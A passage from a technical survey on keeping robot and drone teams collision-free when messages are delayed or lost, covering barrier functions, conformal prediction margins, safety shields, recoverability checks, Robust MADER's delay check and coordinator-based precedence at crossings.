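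Book and Bradley do this for the constant-velocity prediction p̂_j. Their barrier for robot i is

h = |p_i − p̂_j|² − (d + ½aα²)²

where d is the required separation. Since ½aα² covers the prediction error, robots with h ≥ 0 are at least d apart. The proof needs an acceleration limit, a limit on age, and a program that always has a solution. It also assumes that the robots are not closing too fast for the barrier condition when a new message updates the neighbor's velocity.

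Their simulated drones could accelerate at 1.5 m/s² and had to send a message at least every 5 s. After 5 s without a message, the error limit is 18.75 m, although a drone with their top speed of 2 m/s can be at most 10 m from its last reported position. To keep the limit small when drones risk colliding, each drone estimates how uncertain its neighbor's estimate of its position has become and how close the two are to colliding. It transmits when the combined risk reaches a threshold. For two drones 4 m apart with no relative motion, this happens after about 1.5 s.

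In 300 simulated chases with 8 to 16 pursuing drones, no pursuers collided under this rule, and they sent 77.5% fewer messages than under periodic or event-triggered schemes. Those simpler schemes also prevented all collisions, even with one message a second. The simulated network was ideal, however. If a real radio lost a message, the sender would reset its estimate of its neighbor's uncertainty even though that uncertainty hadn't fallen, and might then wait too long to send another.

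For a learned predictor, no formula gives the error, but a designer can measure it. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for turning recorded errors into a limit. *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) applies it to moving obstacles. Collect n prediction errors from independent recordings, sort them, and use the one with rank

⌈(n + 1)(1 − ε)⌉

as the radius, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 999 recordings and ε = 5%, this is the 950th smallest error. A new error exceeds the radius with probability at most ε, whatever the predictor and however the obstacles move, provided that the new error and the recorded ones are exchangeable. This means that their order carries no information, so the new error is equally likely to have any rank.

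The guarantee covers a single prediction step. To cover ten steps together with ε = 1%, each step needs a limit of 0.1%. This takes at least 999 recordings, and with exactly 999, the radius is the largest error among them. A shield also needs separate radii for different data ages, since a radius measured mostly on fresh data would be too small after several messages in a row are lost.

### When the margin changes the neighbor's behavior

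Robots that react to each other undermine the exchangeability assumption. A wider margin makes a robot move differently, its neighbors respond, and the recorded errors no longer describe their motion. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) calls this a chicken-and-egg problem.

Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, measured how much this matters with simulated vehicles that predicted one another's motion with an LSTM. Each vehicle planned a few steps ahead and used the conformal radius as its margin, which was set so that 10% of predictions should fall outside it. The table shows the results for three vehicles.

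| Margin | Predictions outside the radius | Runs with a collision | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Calibrated once | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Recalibrated in four rounds | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Recalibrated, with the predictor retrained | 7.1% | 0% | 97.0% |

The radius that was calibrated only once failed four times as often as intended, yet few runs ended in a collision. A prediction error does harm only if the neighbor is close and nearer than predicted, so a low collision count does not confirm that an error limit is valid.

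The effect was reversed with two vehicles, only one of which used a margin. The radius was meant to let 15% of predictions fall outside it, but only 0.3% did, and the vehicle with the margin was so cautious that some runs ended in deadlock.

Recalibration repeats the recording with the new margin until the radius stops changing. Binny and Dixit prove that this process converges if any change in the radius causes a smaller change in the next round's radius. They did not show that their vehicles meet this condition. In the version without retraining, the radii began to change again when recalibration continued past four rounds.

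*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) adds an allowance for the robots' reaction to a changed margin instead of waiting for that reaction to settle. If a change of margin can raise the error in any mission by at most M, a radius q measured under the old margins becomes q + M under the new ones. The designer must derive M from how strongly the robots' motion and shared algorithms respond to the margin. In simulations of tracking moving targets, the method met its goal of 90% coverage for both ground robots and drones, while a version without M sometimes missed it. The requirement allowed one robot in five to exceed its limit, which would be too lenient for collision avoidance.

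The method treats a whole mission as one sample because errors within a mission depend on each other, so strict limits require many missions. To be 99% confident that at least 90% of future missions will stay within the limit, a designer needs at least 44 independent missions. Raising the 90% to 99.9% increases that minimum to 4,603. Changing the margins requires a new set of missions.

The physical limit ½aα² holds for any maneuver, even a hostile one, as long as the message was true and the neighbor cannot exceed its stated acceleration. A conformal radius can be much smaller when the data is old, but it assumes that the neighbor behaves as it did in the recordings, apart from any change that M covers. A software update to the neighbor's policy can therefore invalidate the radius, but it affects the physical limit only if it also changes the neighbor's maximum acceleration.

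## What to assume about a neighbor that has gone silent

Margins and predictions are both based on a neighbor's last message, so they become less useful as that message ages. The shield eventually needs a rule for a silent neighbor, meaning a known robot from which no recent message has arrived. That robot may be driving normally behind a steel shelf that blocks its messages, or it may have stopped with a flat battery.

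Suppose robots drive at up to 2 m/s and their centers must stay at least 0.5 m apart. A neighbor last reported driving at top speed and has been silent for 3 s. The table shows how much space each rule reserves for that neighbor and which collisions the rule permits.

| Rule | Reserved space | Collisions it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Forget the neighbor | None | Any collision with it |
| Freeze it at its last position | Disc of radius 0.5 m at that position | With a neighbor that drove on |
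| Extrapolate its last velocity | Disc of radius 0.5 m, 6 m farther on | With a neighbor that braked or turned |
| Reserve everything it could reach | Disc of radius 6.5 m | None, as long as the robot can stay outside the disc |
| Assume that it brakes | Disc of radius 1.6 m | With a neighbor that cannot brake or does not know that it should |
| Stop and wait | None | A moving neighbor can drive into the stopped robot |

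Ballotta and Talak's robots ignore a neighbor once its last usable message expires, while Autenrieb and Spiller's assume that it holds its course. Ignoring the neighbor is the most dangerous rule, because it makes the shield least cautious when the shield has the least information.

### How much room a silent robot takes up

The reachable set of a robot is every position it could occupy after a given time. If only its last position and top speed v are known, this is a disc of radius v·t. Adding the required separation gives the area that other robots' centers must avoid:

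2 m/s × 3 s + 0.5 m = 6.5 m

The disc covers 133 m², a third of a 20 m × 20 m room. If the silent robot was last heard from in the middle of the room, the disc covers the whole room after 6.8 s of silence. The age-dependent barrier keeps other robots out of a growing disc like this one, so those near its edge have to retreat at 2 m/s until a message arrives or they reach a wall.

A braking rule stops this growth. For example, if every robot must start braking at 4 m/s² after 0.3 s of silence, a silent robot travels at most 0.6 m before braking and 2²/(2 × 4) = 0.5 m while braking. With the required separation added, the disc's radius is 1.6 m however long the silence lasts, and the disc covers only 2% of the room. The other robots do not know where in the disc the silent one stopped, but they can drive around the whole disc.

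### A robot may not know that it is silent

The braking rule can fail because a robot has a record of when it last sent a message but not of whether anyone received it. If its transmitter has failed, or only its outgoing messages are being lost, it may continue at full speed while its neighbors plan as if it had stopped.

Acknowledgments let a robot work out the latest time at which a silent neighbor will start braking. Each robot adds to its broadcasts the time stamp of the newest message it has received from each neighbor. Robot 1 brakes when its newest message acknowledged by robot 2 is more than 0.3 s old. If the newest message robot 2 has received from robot 1 has time stamp t, robot 2 cannot have acknowledged anything newer. Robot 1 must therefore start braking by t + 0.3 s, whichever direction of the link has failed.

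The rule causes some unnecessary braking, because losing either a message or its acknowledgment can trigger it. In the team of 20 that broadcasts ten times a second with 20% independent loss, the newest acknowledged message for a given neighbor would be older than the 0.3 s limit in about 10% of broadcast intervals. With four close neighbors, this would happen for at least one of them in 36% of intervals. A limit of 0.6 s reduces this to 0.6% but increases the radius to 2.2 m. Bursty losses would require a longer limit. The rule should apply only to neighbors close enough to matter, or a robot would stop whenever another drove out of radio range.

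A shared timeout is simpler. Both robots use the same limit, and each brakes when it has received nothing from the other for that long. This works when an obstacle blocks the link in both directions. If only robot 1's messages are lost, robot 2 stops but robot 1 drives on. Robot 1 can avoid robot 2 because it still receives robot 2's position, but it becomes dangerous for robot 2 to start moving again on the assumption that robot 1 has stopped too. With a shared timeout alone, a stopped robot must therefore wait until contact returns.

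### Shields that need no messages

Robots don't need to rely on messages if each robot's permitted actions are safe whatever permitted actions the others take. On a grid, a designer can calculate these actions in advance. In *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis derive them from a central shield, which lists the safe joint actions (combinations of one action per robot).

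Suppose two robots are on opposite sides of an empty cell. Each can enter it or wait, and every combination is safe except both entering. The procedure starts from one safe combination, such as both waiting, and tries to add one robot's actions at a time. It accepts an action only if every combination the action makes possible is safe. Starting from both waiting, it can allow robot 1 to enter because robot 2 can only wait. It then cannot allow robot 2 to enter, because robot 1 might enter too. This gives robot 1 the right of way and rules out robot 2 entering alone, which would also have been safe.

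Each robot must also be able to update its shield's internal state without knowing which actions the others took. The procedure rejects any action that would make this update ambiguous.

In the grid tests, two robots with five actions each had 25 joint actions. The central shield blocked an average of 1.70 of these, and the message-free shields blocked 2.93. The extra restrictions apply mainly when the robots are close, which is when they most need room to maneuver. Even so, robots that learned with either kind of shield earned similar rewards on most of the four maps, and none collided. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* tries to recover some of the lost freedom by preparing several sets of local rules, each proved safe in advance, and letting the robots learn which set to use.

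These message-free shields still require all robots to observe the same safety information, such as their relative positions, which is not possible when a shelf blocks a robot's view. In *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments*, Melcer, Amato and Tripakis (2024) let each robot see something different, but allow it to take only actions that are safe in every situation consistent with what it sees. Whether such an action exists depends on who has the right of way in each situation, and there are too many ways to assign right of way to try them all. Melcer and colleagues therefore write the requirements as logical conditions and use a SAT solver, a program that searches for true-or-false values that satisfy them.

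One test resembles a radio link with long gaps. Two robots on a 6 × 6 grid must move at every step and can see only adjacent cells. Each has a flashlight that reveals the other robot up to five cells away for one step and then needs several steps to recharge. With a three-step recharge, robots under the message-free shields earned an average reward of 65, compared with 85 under a central shield with full visibility. With a six-step recharge, the averages were −24 and 77. When the message-free shields also used information from one previous step, their averages rose to 75 with the short recharge and 30 with the long one, because a robot that has just seen the other can rule out cells the other could not have reached yet.

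Yang and Yoshida (2026), in *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, give each robot's shield a longer memory by having it track every situation that fits the robot's observations so far. The shield permits only actions that are safe in all of these situations. Even robots that see nothing can pass each other this way if they know their starting positions and follow a sequence of moves fixed in advance.

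Yang and Yoshida ran tests on small random grids, with robots that chose at random among their permitted actions. On a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles, 73% of runs with two unshielded robots ended in a collision. The table shows the results with Yang and Yoshida's least restrictive shield.

| Robots | Viewing radius | Runs in which all robots reached their targets | Runs in which a shield had no safe action to offer |
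|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 cells | 93% | 0% |
| 2 | 1 cell | 91% | 0% |
| 2 | None | 30% | 33% |
| 3 | 2 cells | 53% | 2% |
| 3 | 1 cell | 26% | 41% |

The tests recorded no collisions in these runs, but they counted a collision only when two robots occupied the same cell, so robots could swap places by driving through each other without it counting as a collision. A real robot also has to do something when its shield has no safe action. A more cautious shield never ran out of actions, but it often kept the robots from moving, and only about 5% of runs with two robots succeeded.

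The permissions are also only as reliable as the environment model they are derived from. Melcer and colleagues report that several versions of their model contained subtle but serious bugs before they arrived at an accurate one. Because central shields grow quickly with team size, these methods currently suit a few robots at a junction better than a fleet.

### A warehouse fleet that loses messages

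Sun, Xu and Malikopoulos (2026), in *Hierarchical Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Warehouse Robot Coordination under Communication Loss*, simulated much larger teams, of 20 to 100 robots, on a grid with shelves and aisles. They divided the robots into four fixed groups, each with a coordinator that always has the positions of its own robots. The groups exchange positions through messages that can be lost. When a message is missing, a recurrent neural network estimates its contents from earlier messages.

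A trained policy proposes one action for each robot in a group: up, down, left, right or WAIT. The group's shield then lists the cells that each robot of another group could occupy after one step. On open floor, these are the robot's present cell and the four next to it. The shield rejects the proposed actions if they would put one of the group's robots on any listed cell, or make two robots of the group collide or swap places. It then looks for a safe alternative, starting with those that change the fewest actions. In the tests, it could change the actions of at most two robots and examine up to 500 alternatives. If none passes, every robot in the group waits.

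Sun and colleagues observed no collisions at 20% message loss in 100 test runs at each of five team sizes from 40 to 100 robots. The shield changed between 3.5% and 7.9% of the proposed actions and examined 36 alternatives or fewer on average. They also tested how many robots reached their goals at 40% and 60% loss but give collision rates only for 20%.

The proof by Sun and colleagues covers one step and assumes that the shield knows the exact position of every robot in the other groups, as it does when the current message has arrived. If the message is missing, the shield builds the five cells around an estimated position, and an error of one cell can leave out the cell the robot enters. As they acknowledge, the proof therefore does not cover missing messages, which the network was added to handle. Because one message carries the positions of a whole group, a single loss in the team of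 100 affects the data on 25 robots.

The shield applies the WAIT fallback without checking it. Waiting is safe when positions are exact, because every other group either waits too or avoids all the cells a waiting robot could occupy. But if a position estimate is wrong, another group may send a robot into the cell where one is waiting.

A designer could restore the guarantee by replacing the estimate with larger reachable sets. A robot could be in any of 13 cells at the next step after one missed message, or any of 41 after three, although shelves would rule out many of them. The robots would wait more often because of these larger sets. The policy could still use the network's estimates to choose good actions, while the shield relied only on received positions.

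### Neighbors that maneuver against the robot

Reachable sets cover whatever a neighbor does while it is silent. A shield with current data can also fail if a neighbor turns or accelerates in a way that the barrier function does not allow for. *Adversarially Robust Geometric Safety Certificates for Nonholonomic Robots Against Maneuvering Obstacles* (Sah, Banday and Keshavan, 2026) shows that such a failure can go unnoticed. It starts with a barrier for car-like robots that assumes each obstacle keeps its velocity. In one simulated run, the controller satisfied its constraint in 92% of control cycles, but in 6.9% of cycles the true barrier value fell faster than the rule allows because the obstacles were maneuvering, and the robot collided.

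Their remedy summarizes the obstacle's ability to maneuver in one number:

κ = a + v·ω

where a, v and ω are its maximum acceleration, speed and turning rate. No maneuver can change its velocity by more than κ per second. The obstacles in the main tests had a κ of 0.98 m/s². In a head-on encounter, the original barrier permits a closing speed proportional to the clearance. The new barrier subtracts the amount by which the obstacle could change its velocity before contact, divided by a design factor that was 3 in the tests. At a clearance of 8 m, this lowers the highest permitted closing speed from 4.0 to 3.2 m/s.

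The guarantee requires the robot to maneuver better than the obstacle. The weaker of its braking and steering abilities must exceed κ by enough to cover the remaining terms in the calculation. A car-like robot steers less effectively at low speed and cannot steer when stationary, so the proof also requires a minimum speed, which was 1 m/s in the simulations. The theorem therefore does not cover a robot that responds to danger by stopping.

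The proof shows that, with a single obstacle, a safe action exists at the boundary of the safe set. With several obstacles, the constraints may conflict, so Sah and colleagues also tested versions that penalize violations of the new constraint instead of forbidding them. These versions lose the formal guarantee but did better in simulation. With 15 moving obstacles, none trying to cause a collision, the original barrier became negative in 54% of runs, and 10% of runs ended in a collision. All versions of the new barrier reduced both rates, and the best results came from one that starts to react before the constraint reaches its limit.

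If κ is unknown, the robot can estimate it from the obstacle's recent motion, with an allowance for sensor noise. With this method, fewer than 7% of runs ended in a collision, compared with 43% for the original barrier. The estimate is valid only if the obstacle made the hardest maneuver it is capable of during the observation window. The robot will underestimate the capability of a neighbor that has only driven gently, and it can't estimate κ for one that is both silent and out of sight.

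### Detecting neighbors with onboard sensors

A robot that sees its neighbors early enough does not need to guess where a silent one is. In *Decentralized Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Safe Collision Avoidance in Quadrotor Teams*, Goarin, Li and colleagues (2024) calculate how early that is for drones that fly at up to 1.5 m/s, accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and must keep their centers D = 0.8 m apart. In the worst case, two drones detect each other while flying head-on at a combined speed of w = 3 m/s.

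Because the drones control acceleration, the barrier h = R² − D² at distance R leads to a constraint on its second derivative:

h″ + α₂h′ + α₁h ≥ 0

The gains α₁ = 36 and α₂ = 22 determine how early a drone must react. At the moment of detection, h′ is −2Rw. If the drone brakes at its limit a, the constraint becomes

α₁R² + 2(a − α₂w)R + 2w² − α₁D² ≥ 0

which holds from R = 3.60 m upward. Two further conditions ensure that the pair starts in the safe set. Here one requires a range of at most about 3.55 m, and the other requires only the separation of 0.8 m itself. The published formula takes the smallest of the three ranges, but all three conditions must hold, and the 3.60 m used in the experiments is the largest. Goarin and colleagues add 0.3 m for the distance that the drones can cover in one planning step of 0.1 s, which gives 3.9 m.

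This is about twice the distance the drones need for braking. If they started 1.93 m apart and both braked fully from 1.5 m/s, they would stop 0.8 m apart. The required range is longer because these gains make the drones slow down gradually, so a designer who changes the gains must recalculate the range, even if the drones and the sensor stay the same. With a sensor that sees only 2 m, the same drones could fly at just under 0.7 m/s.

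At 3.9 m, the drone has at least one action that satisfies the constraint for one neighbor, but that action may bring it closer to another. A stricter bound, about 4.1 m for these drones, guarantees that any action at the moment of detection satisfies the constraints for all neighbors.

In simulations with up to five drones and five obstacles, no drone came too close with the 3.9 m range. Denser scenes had up to four violations in ten runs. Some violations also occurred with unlimited range, because the controller sometimes found no solution in a crowd. With a 1 m range, violations rose sharply.

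Goarin and colleagues also flew three real drones through a shared crossing point with three obstacles. The drones made five round trips and kept the required distances throughout. A motion-capture system measured their positions, which they exchanged by radio. The flights tested a limit on the distance at which a drone takes account of its neighbors, but not an onboard sensor, which might miss a drone or have its view blocked. At a blind corner, a sensor's usable range is the distance to the corner's edge, whatever its specification, so a robot has to slow down there.

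### When a fallback maneuver is safe

Several of these rules end with the robot braking. Like any fallback maneuver, braking is safe only if the robot can finish it without a collision, which depends on what its neighbors do in the meantime. Suppose two robots approach head-on at 1 m/s each. One brakes at up to 2 m/s² and needs 0.25 m to stop, and the other brakes at up to 0.5 m/s² and needs 1 m. If they start only 1 m farther apart than the required separation, they will violate that separation even if both brake as hard as they can, because together they need 1.25 m to stop.

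The shield in *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks whether each nearby pair of robots could stop safely before the robots act. Each robot has a prepared stopping maneuver that suits its brakes and steering, and the shield simulates both maneuvers until the robots are at rest. The pair is recoverable if the robots keep the required separation throughout and never approach each other too fast for the distance between them.

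At each step, the shield predicts where the proposed actions would take the robots and tests whether each pair would still be recoverable from there. If not, it mixes the proposed action u with the stopping action u_s:

u_s + λ(u − u_s)

It tries values of λ from 1 down to 0 and uses the first that passes. If the pair is recoverable now, λ = 0 always passes, because one step of the stopping maneuvers leaves the robots on the same safe path to rest. So the robots have a safe action at every step, even when the usual barrier program has no solution. The proof requires each pair to be recoverable when the robots first come within 3 m of the required separation.

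All robots connected through nearby pairs must use the same λ. When Kim and colleagues let each robot choose its own, in half of the 50 simulations with 30 robots, some pair of robots chose values that passed their individual checks but failed in combination. Each robot had assumed its neighbor would use the same value. Agreeing on a common λ requires messages, so a robot that loses contact should use λ = 0, which it can do alone.

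The full method had no safety violations in 150 simulations with 10, 20 or 30 robots, and 86% of robots reached their goals in the 30-robot teams. Without the recoverability check, 90% reached their goals, but robots violated the required separation in 86% of runs. A shield that assumed the same braking ability for every robot led to violations in 28% of runs, so the simulated stopping maneuvers have to match how the real robots brake. Kim and colleagues also tested the method on five real robots at up to 0.3 m/s. All five reached their goals without a collision, but robots collided when the check was switched off.

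The guarantee depends on the neighbor carrying out its own stopping maneuver. Guarding against every action the neighbors could take again did badly in dense teams. With 30 robots, only 5% reached their goals safely.

The braking rule and the recoverability check protect robots that lose communication only if the simulated maneuver includes the time before braking starts. In the head-on example, the robots need 1.25 m beyond the required separation if both brake immediately. If each may drive on for 0.3 s after its last acknowledged message, they need another 0.6 m. The shield should therefore slow such a pair while they are still communicating, before the distance beyond the required separation falls below 1.85 m.

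## Agreeing on motions before carrying them out

The recoverability check of Kim and colleagues ends every proposed action with a stopping maneuver that the neighbors can count on. A team can extend this idea to whole planned motions. Each robot follows a motion already known to be safe and switches to a new one only after checking it against the motions the others have committed to. If a message is late, the robot stays on its old motion longer. If two drones approach each other at 10 m/s each, a reactive shield with data 0.3 s old could need up to 6 m of extra margin, while a drone with a safe planned motion only has to wait a little over 0.3 s before changing it.

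### Two plans published 10 ms apart

Drones A and B are flying safely when both plan new trajectories that would take them through the same point at the same time. A publishes its plan at 0 ms and B at 10 ms. Each message takes 50 ms to arrive, so neither drone receives the other's plan before it finishes planning its own. The table compares drones that commit to a new plan at once with drones that first wait 75 ms, a period called the delay check.

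| Time | Commit at once | Commit after a 75 ms delay check |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | A publishes its plan and starts to fly it | A publishes its plan but flies its old one |
| 10 ms | B does the same | B does the same |
| 50 ms | B receives A's plan, after both have committed | B finds the conflict and discards its plan |
| 60 ms | A receives B's plan | A finds the conflict and discards its plan |
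| Afterwards | The drones are on a collision course unless one replans in time | Both fly their old trajectories and plan again |

The wait works only if it is long enough. If messages took 100 ms, B would receive A's plan 15 ms after its own delay check had ended, and A would receive B's plan 35 ms after its check. By then, both would be flying conflicting trajectories. Both robots miss the conflict during their checks only if A's message takes more than 85 ms and B's takes more than 65 ms. If either message is faster, the robot receiving it discards its own plan, which prevents the collision.

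### How Robust MADER works

*Robust MADER* (Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues, 2022) describes a trajectory planner for drones built around such a delay check. The planner revises MADER, an earlier MIT planner in which a drone commits to a new trajectory after two quick checks. MADER worked well in simulation, but when the team flew real drones, they noticed that "there are always communication delays", as Kondo says in *New algorithm keeps drones from colliding in midair* (MIT News).

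Under Robust MADER, each drone repeats these steps at its own pace, without waiting for the others to start:

1. It optimizes a new trajectory that avoids every trajectory it has stored from the other drones.
2. It checks the result against trajectories that arrived during the optimization and starts again if there is a conflict.
3. It publishes the result as a proposal while it continues to fly its committed trajectory.
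4. During the delay check, it repeatedly compares the proposal with all stored trajectories, including new arrivals. If it finds a conflict, it discards the proposal.
5. If it finds none by the end of the delay check, it commits to the proposal. In either case it then publishes the trajectory it is committed to.

Drone B cannot tell whether drone A will adopt A's latest proposal, so B stores and avoids both that proposal and A's committed trajectory. When A's next committed trajectory arrives, B deletes everything it received from A earlier. Applied literally, this rule works only if messages arrive in order, because a late committed trajectory from the previous round would delete a newer proposal. Sequence numbers would let B recognize the late message.

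Kondo, Figueroa and colleagues (2023), in a longer paper also titled *Robust MADER*, prove that the drones cannot collide if

δ_max ≤ δ_DC

where δ_max is the longest message delay and δ_DC is the length of the delay check. They go through twelve combinations of when one drone publishes and when the other receives, but the central argument is short. Suppose A and B have committed to conflicting proposals, and B published second. B finished its delay check at least δ_DC after A published, so A's proposal had arrived by then and B would have found the conflict. The older committed trajectories remain safe because every drone also checks its proposals against those.

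The proof holds without the check in step 2. When Kondo and colleagues left it out, the drones still avoided all collisions but took longer and stopped more often, because they published more proposals that they then had to discard.

A message that is lost or takes longer than δ_DC breaks the proof's assumption. The drones may still avoid a collision if the message in the other direction arrives in time, as in the timeline. Kondo and colleagues state that their method does not handle complete loss of communication.

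### Simulated swaps and real flights

In the 2022 simulations, ten drones with a speed limit of 10 m/s swapped places across a circle of radius 10 m. Kondo and colleagues ran each setting 100 times, with added delays of 0, 50 and 100 ms. They compared Robust MADER with MADER and with EGO-Swarm, in which drones broadcast their trajectories at a fixed rate and check for conflicts on receipt.

| Planner | Runs with a collision (0 / 50 / 100 ms) | Average travel time (0 / 50 / 100 ms) |
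|---|---|---|
| MADER | 15 / 38 / 42% | 6.3 / 6.3 / 6.3 s |
| EGO-Swarm | 64 / 84 / 84% | 7.2 / 7.2 / 7.3 s |
| EGO-Swarm, half the speed limit | 14 / 25 / 22% | 11.7 / 11.7 / 11.8 s |
| Robust MADER, delay check covers every message | 0 / 0 / 0% | 7.3 / 8.0 / 10.4 s |
| Robust MADER, delay check covers about 75% of messages | 0 / 0 / 0% | 6.8 / 6.9 / 7.3 s |

MADER had collisions even without added delay, because the busy computer delayed some messages. With 100 ms of added delay, the full delay check made the trip 65% longer than under MADER. The shorter check made it only 17% longer and also prevented every collision, although the proof does not cover this check. An undetected conflict requires conflicting plans and late messages in both directions, so 300 runs may be too few to reveal one.

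In the 2023 simulations, which added delays of up to 300 ms, Kondo and colleagues recorded no collisions in 500 runs with Robust MADER, but two runs ended in deadlock. MADER's share of collision-free runs fell from 95% with no added delay to 70% at 300 ms. EDG-Team, in which drones plan jointly when they are crowded, avoided collisions in 99–100% of runs. In a test with ten moving obstacles and 50 ms of delay, Robust MADER raised the share of collision-free runs only from 99% to 100%, while the average trip grew from 10.5 to 15.8 s.

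In *Delay-Aware Distributed Multi-Robot Motion Planning*, Tajbakhsh, Saravanos and colleagues (2025) studied how delay affects robots that adjust their plans over several rounds of messages until the plans match. The usual calculation gives old and new messages the same weight, so it treats an outdated plan as a real disagreement, and the error accumulates from round to round. To reduce this error, they gave older messages less weight.

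Kondo and colleagues also made 22 flights with up to six drones, whose positions came partly from a motion-capture system. In five one-minute flights with MADER, a separate safety mechanism detected seven potential collisions. The mechanism detected none in five flights with Robust MADER over the same kind of network. However, the drones stood still for 7–12 s per flight, up from 1–4 s with MADER. In one flight, two drones published conflicting trajectories 10 ms apart. Both found the conflict during the delay check and kept their old trajectories.

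In the other twelve flights, the drones sent messages directly to each other instead of through a router. Messages took 50 ms on average and 483 ms at worst, and about a quarter took longer than the 50 ms delay check. The drones flew at up to 5.8 m/s without a collision, although the proof did not apply. One flight ended in deadlock.

In three of these flights, a hardware fault kept one of the six drones from publishing its trajectory. That drone still received the others' trajectories and could plan around them. But the others could have committed to trajectories that crossed its path, and it would then have had to find a new trajectory in time.

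### Long delays in crowded surroundings

A longer delay check keeps a drone on its old trajectory for longer, which is a problem when obstacles move. In *DREAM*, Şenbaşlar and Sukhatme (2023) tested Robust MADER in a simulated forest with 25 or 50 moving obstacles and 16 or 32 robots. Messages took up to 1 s, and the delay check lasted 1.1 s. Between 87% and 97% of the robots failed to reach their goals because of deadlock. Fewer than 1% collided with a teammate, though we would expect none to, given the proof.

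The forest itself caused much of the deadlock. A single robot, which has no teammates' plans to avoid, got stuck in 57% of runs with 25 moving obstacles, compared with 87% of robots in a team of 16 at the same tree density.

Şenbaşlar and Sukhatme's planner, DREAM, needs no limit on delay. Each robot senses its teammates' positions, and both robots in a pair calculate the same plane between them at each moment. A robot must plan on its own side of the current plane and of earlier ones. When it finishes a plan, it announces when it began planning, and its teammates discard the planes from before that time. A robot that misses the announcement keeps the old planes, so it has less room to move but remains safe.

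In open space, none of 16 robots using DREAM collided, even when messages took 5 s on average and 75% were lost. But 51% ended in deadlock, and the growing number of planes raised the average planning time from 0.17 to 1.04 s. With 50 moving obstacles and the same message delay and loss, 6.7% of the robots collided with a teammate because the planner prioritizes avoiding obstacles.

### When no new plan passes the checks

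A robot may have to stay on its committed trajectory indefinitely, so the trajectory needs a safe ending. *R3R* (Vielmetti, Agrawal and Panagou, 2025) requires each committed trajectory to end in a fallback maneuver that the robot can continue forever, such as circling for an aircraft that cannot stop. The robot first checks whether it can start this maneuver as late as possible on its planned route, then checks earlier starting points until it finds a trajectory that conflicts with no neighbor's committed trajectory.

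They also derive the radio range that this check needs. Every committed trajectory must stay within a radius R of the point where the robot planned it. A neighbor may now be at one edge of its circle and later fly to the opposite edge, 2R away, while the robot itself moves up to R. To keep a separation δ, the robot must therefore hear every neighbor within

3R + δ

In simulations with up to 128 vehicles, a radio range of 16 units and a separation of 0.5 limited R to 5.16. No vehicles came too close in five runs of each scenario, and 97% reached their goals in the largest scenario. The proof assumes that messages arrive instantly and that no two neighbors commit at the same moment. Vielmetti and colleagues suggest using Robust MADER's repeated checks to relax the second assumption.

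*Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* (Schildbach, 2025) presents a method that needs no messages between robots. Each robot has a defined contingency trajectory, and planes midway between robots keep them apart. The method guarantees collision avoidance if all the robots follow it, and Schildbach demonstrates it in two numerical examples.

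### A coordinator that decides who goes first

Robots in warehouses and mines often follow set paths, so a team can agree on the order in which they use each crossing. In *Provably Safe Multi-Robot Coordination with Unreliable Communication*, Mannucci, Pallottino and Pecora give this task to a central computer. It calculates the area that each robot sweeps along its path, marks every stretch where two areas overlap as a critical section, and decides which robot has precedence there. It then sends each robot a limit, which is the farthest point on its path it may currently drive to. A robot can follow another through a shared stretch because its limit moves forward as the leader advances.

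The coordinator may reverse an earlier decision, for example if a robot with precedence is running late. This is dangerous when messages are slow. If robot 1 receives permission to enter before robot 2 learns that it must now yield, both may enter. Before ordering a robot to yield, the coordinator therefore tests whether it can still stop. The test looks ahead by

Δ = T_c + 2τ + 2T_i + t_b

where T_c is the coordinator's update period, τ the longest message delay, T_i the robot's control period and t_b its longest braking time. Starting from the robot's last report, the test assumes that the robot accelerates as hard as it can for the whole time Δ and only then brakes. If it would still stop before the critical section, it can yield.

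In the simulations, T_c was 1 s, T_i was 0.03 s, and the robots drove at up to 4 m/s and braked at 3 m/s². With τ = 0.1 s, a robot at full speed can be told to yield only if it is at least 13 m from the crossing. With τ = 2 s, this distance is 28 m. Longer delays make the coordinator less flexible because it has to settle the crossing order earlier.

If both robots can stop, the coordinator may choose either order. If only one can stop, that one yields, and if neither can, the earlier decision stands.

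Delay alone cannot cause a collision under these rules. A yield order arrives while the robot can still obey it, and until then the robot keeps to its old limit. Old reports are also safe, because robots only move forward along their paths. An old report places the leader farther back than it is, so the follower stops earlier than necessary. The proof assumes that τ is a true upper limit and that the robots stay within their swept areas.

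### Lost commands

If messages can be lost, reversing an order has four possible outcomes. The table shows their probabilities when each command arrives with probability p = 99.9%.

| Order to yield | Permission to enter | Result | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrives | Arrives | The order changes as intended | 99.8% |
| Arrives | Lost | Both robots wait | 0.1% |
| Lost | Arrives | Both may enter, and a collision is possible | 0.1% |
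| Lost | Lost | The old order remains | 0.0001% |

Mannucci and colleagues reduce the risk by sending each command several times. If the network loses each copy independently with probability η, it loses all N copies with probability η^N. To deliver a command with probability p, the coordinator needs

N ≥ log(1 − p) / log η

copies. For 20% loss and 99.9% delivery, this gives log(0.001)/log(0.2) = 4.3, so five copies are necessary. They raise the probability of delivery to 99.97%. With the bursty losses of the earlier team of 20, however, all five copies would disappear about 10% of the time.

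The copies also use bandwidth. For n robots, the network can carry the load if

n(N_i·b_i/T_i + N·b_c/T_c) ≤ γB

where b_i and b_c are the sizes of a report and a command, N_i is the number of copies of each report, B is the network's capacity and γ is the share reserved for coordination. With 100-byte messages, five copies of each command and the periods from the simulations, each robot needs about 31 kbit/s, mostly for its own reports. Half of a 1 Mbit/s channel would then support 16 robots.

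Acknowledgments could prevent the dangerous outcome. Each robot's report already contains the last limit it received, so the coordinator could wait to let one robot enter until the other has confirmed that it received the order to yield. A lost message would then only cause waiting. Mannucci and colleagues decided against acknowledgments because handling missing ones would complicate the algorithm.

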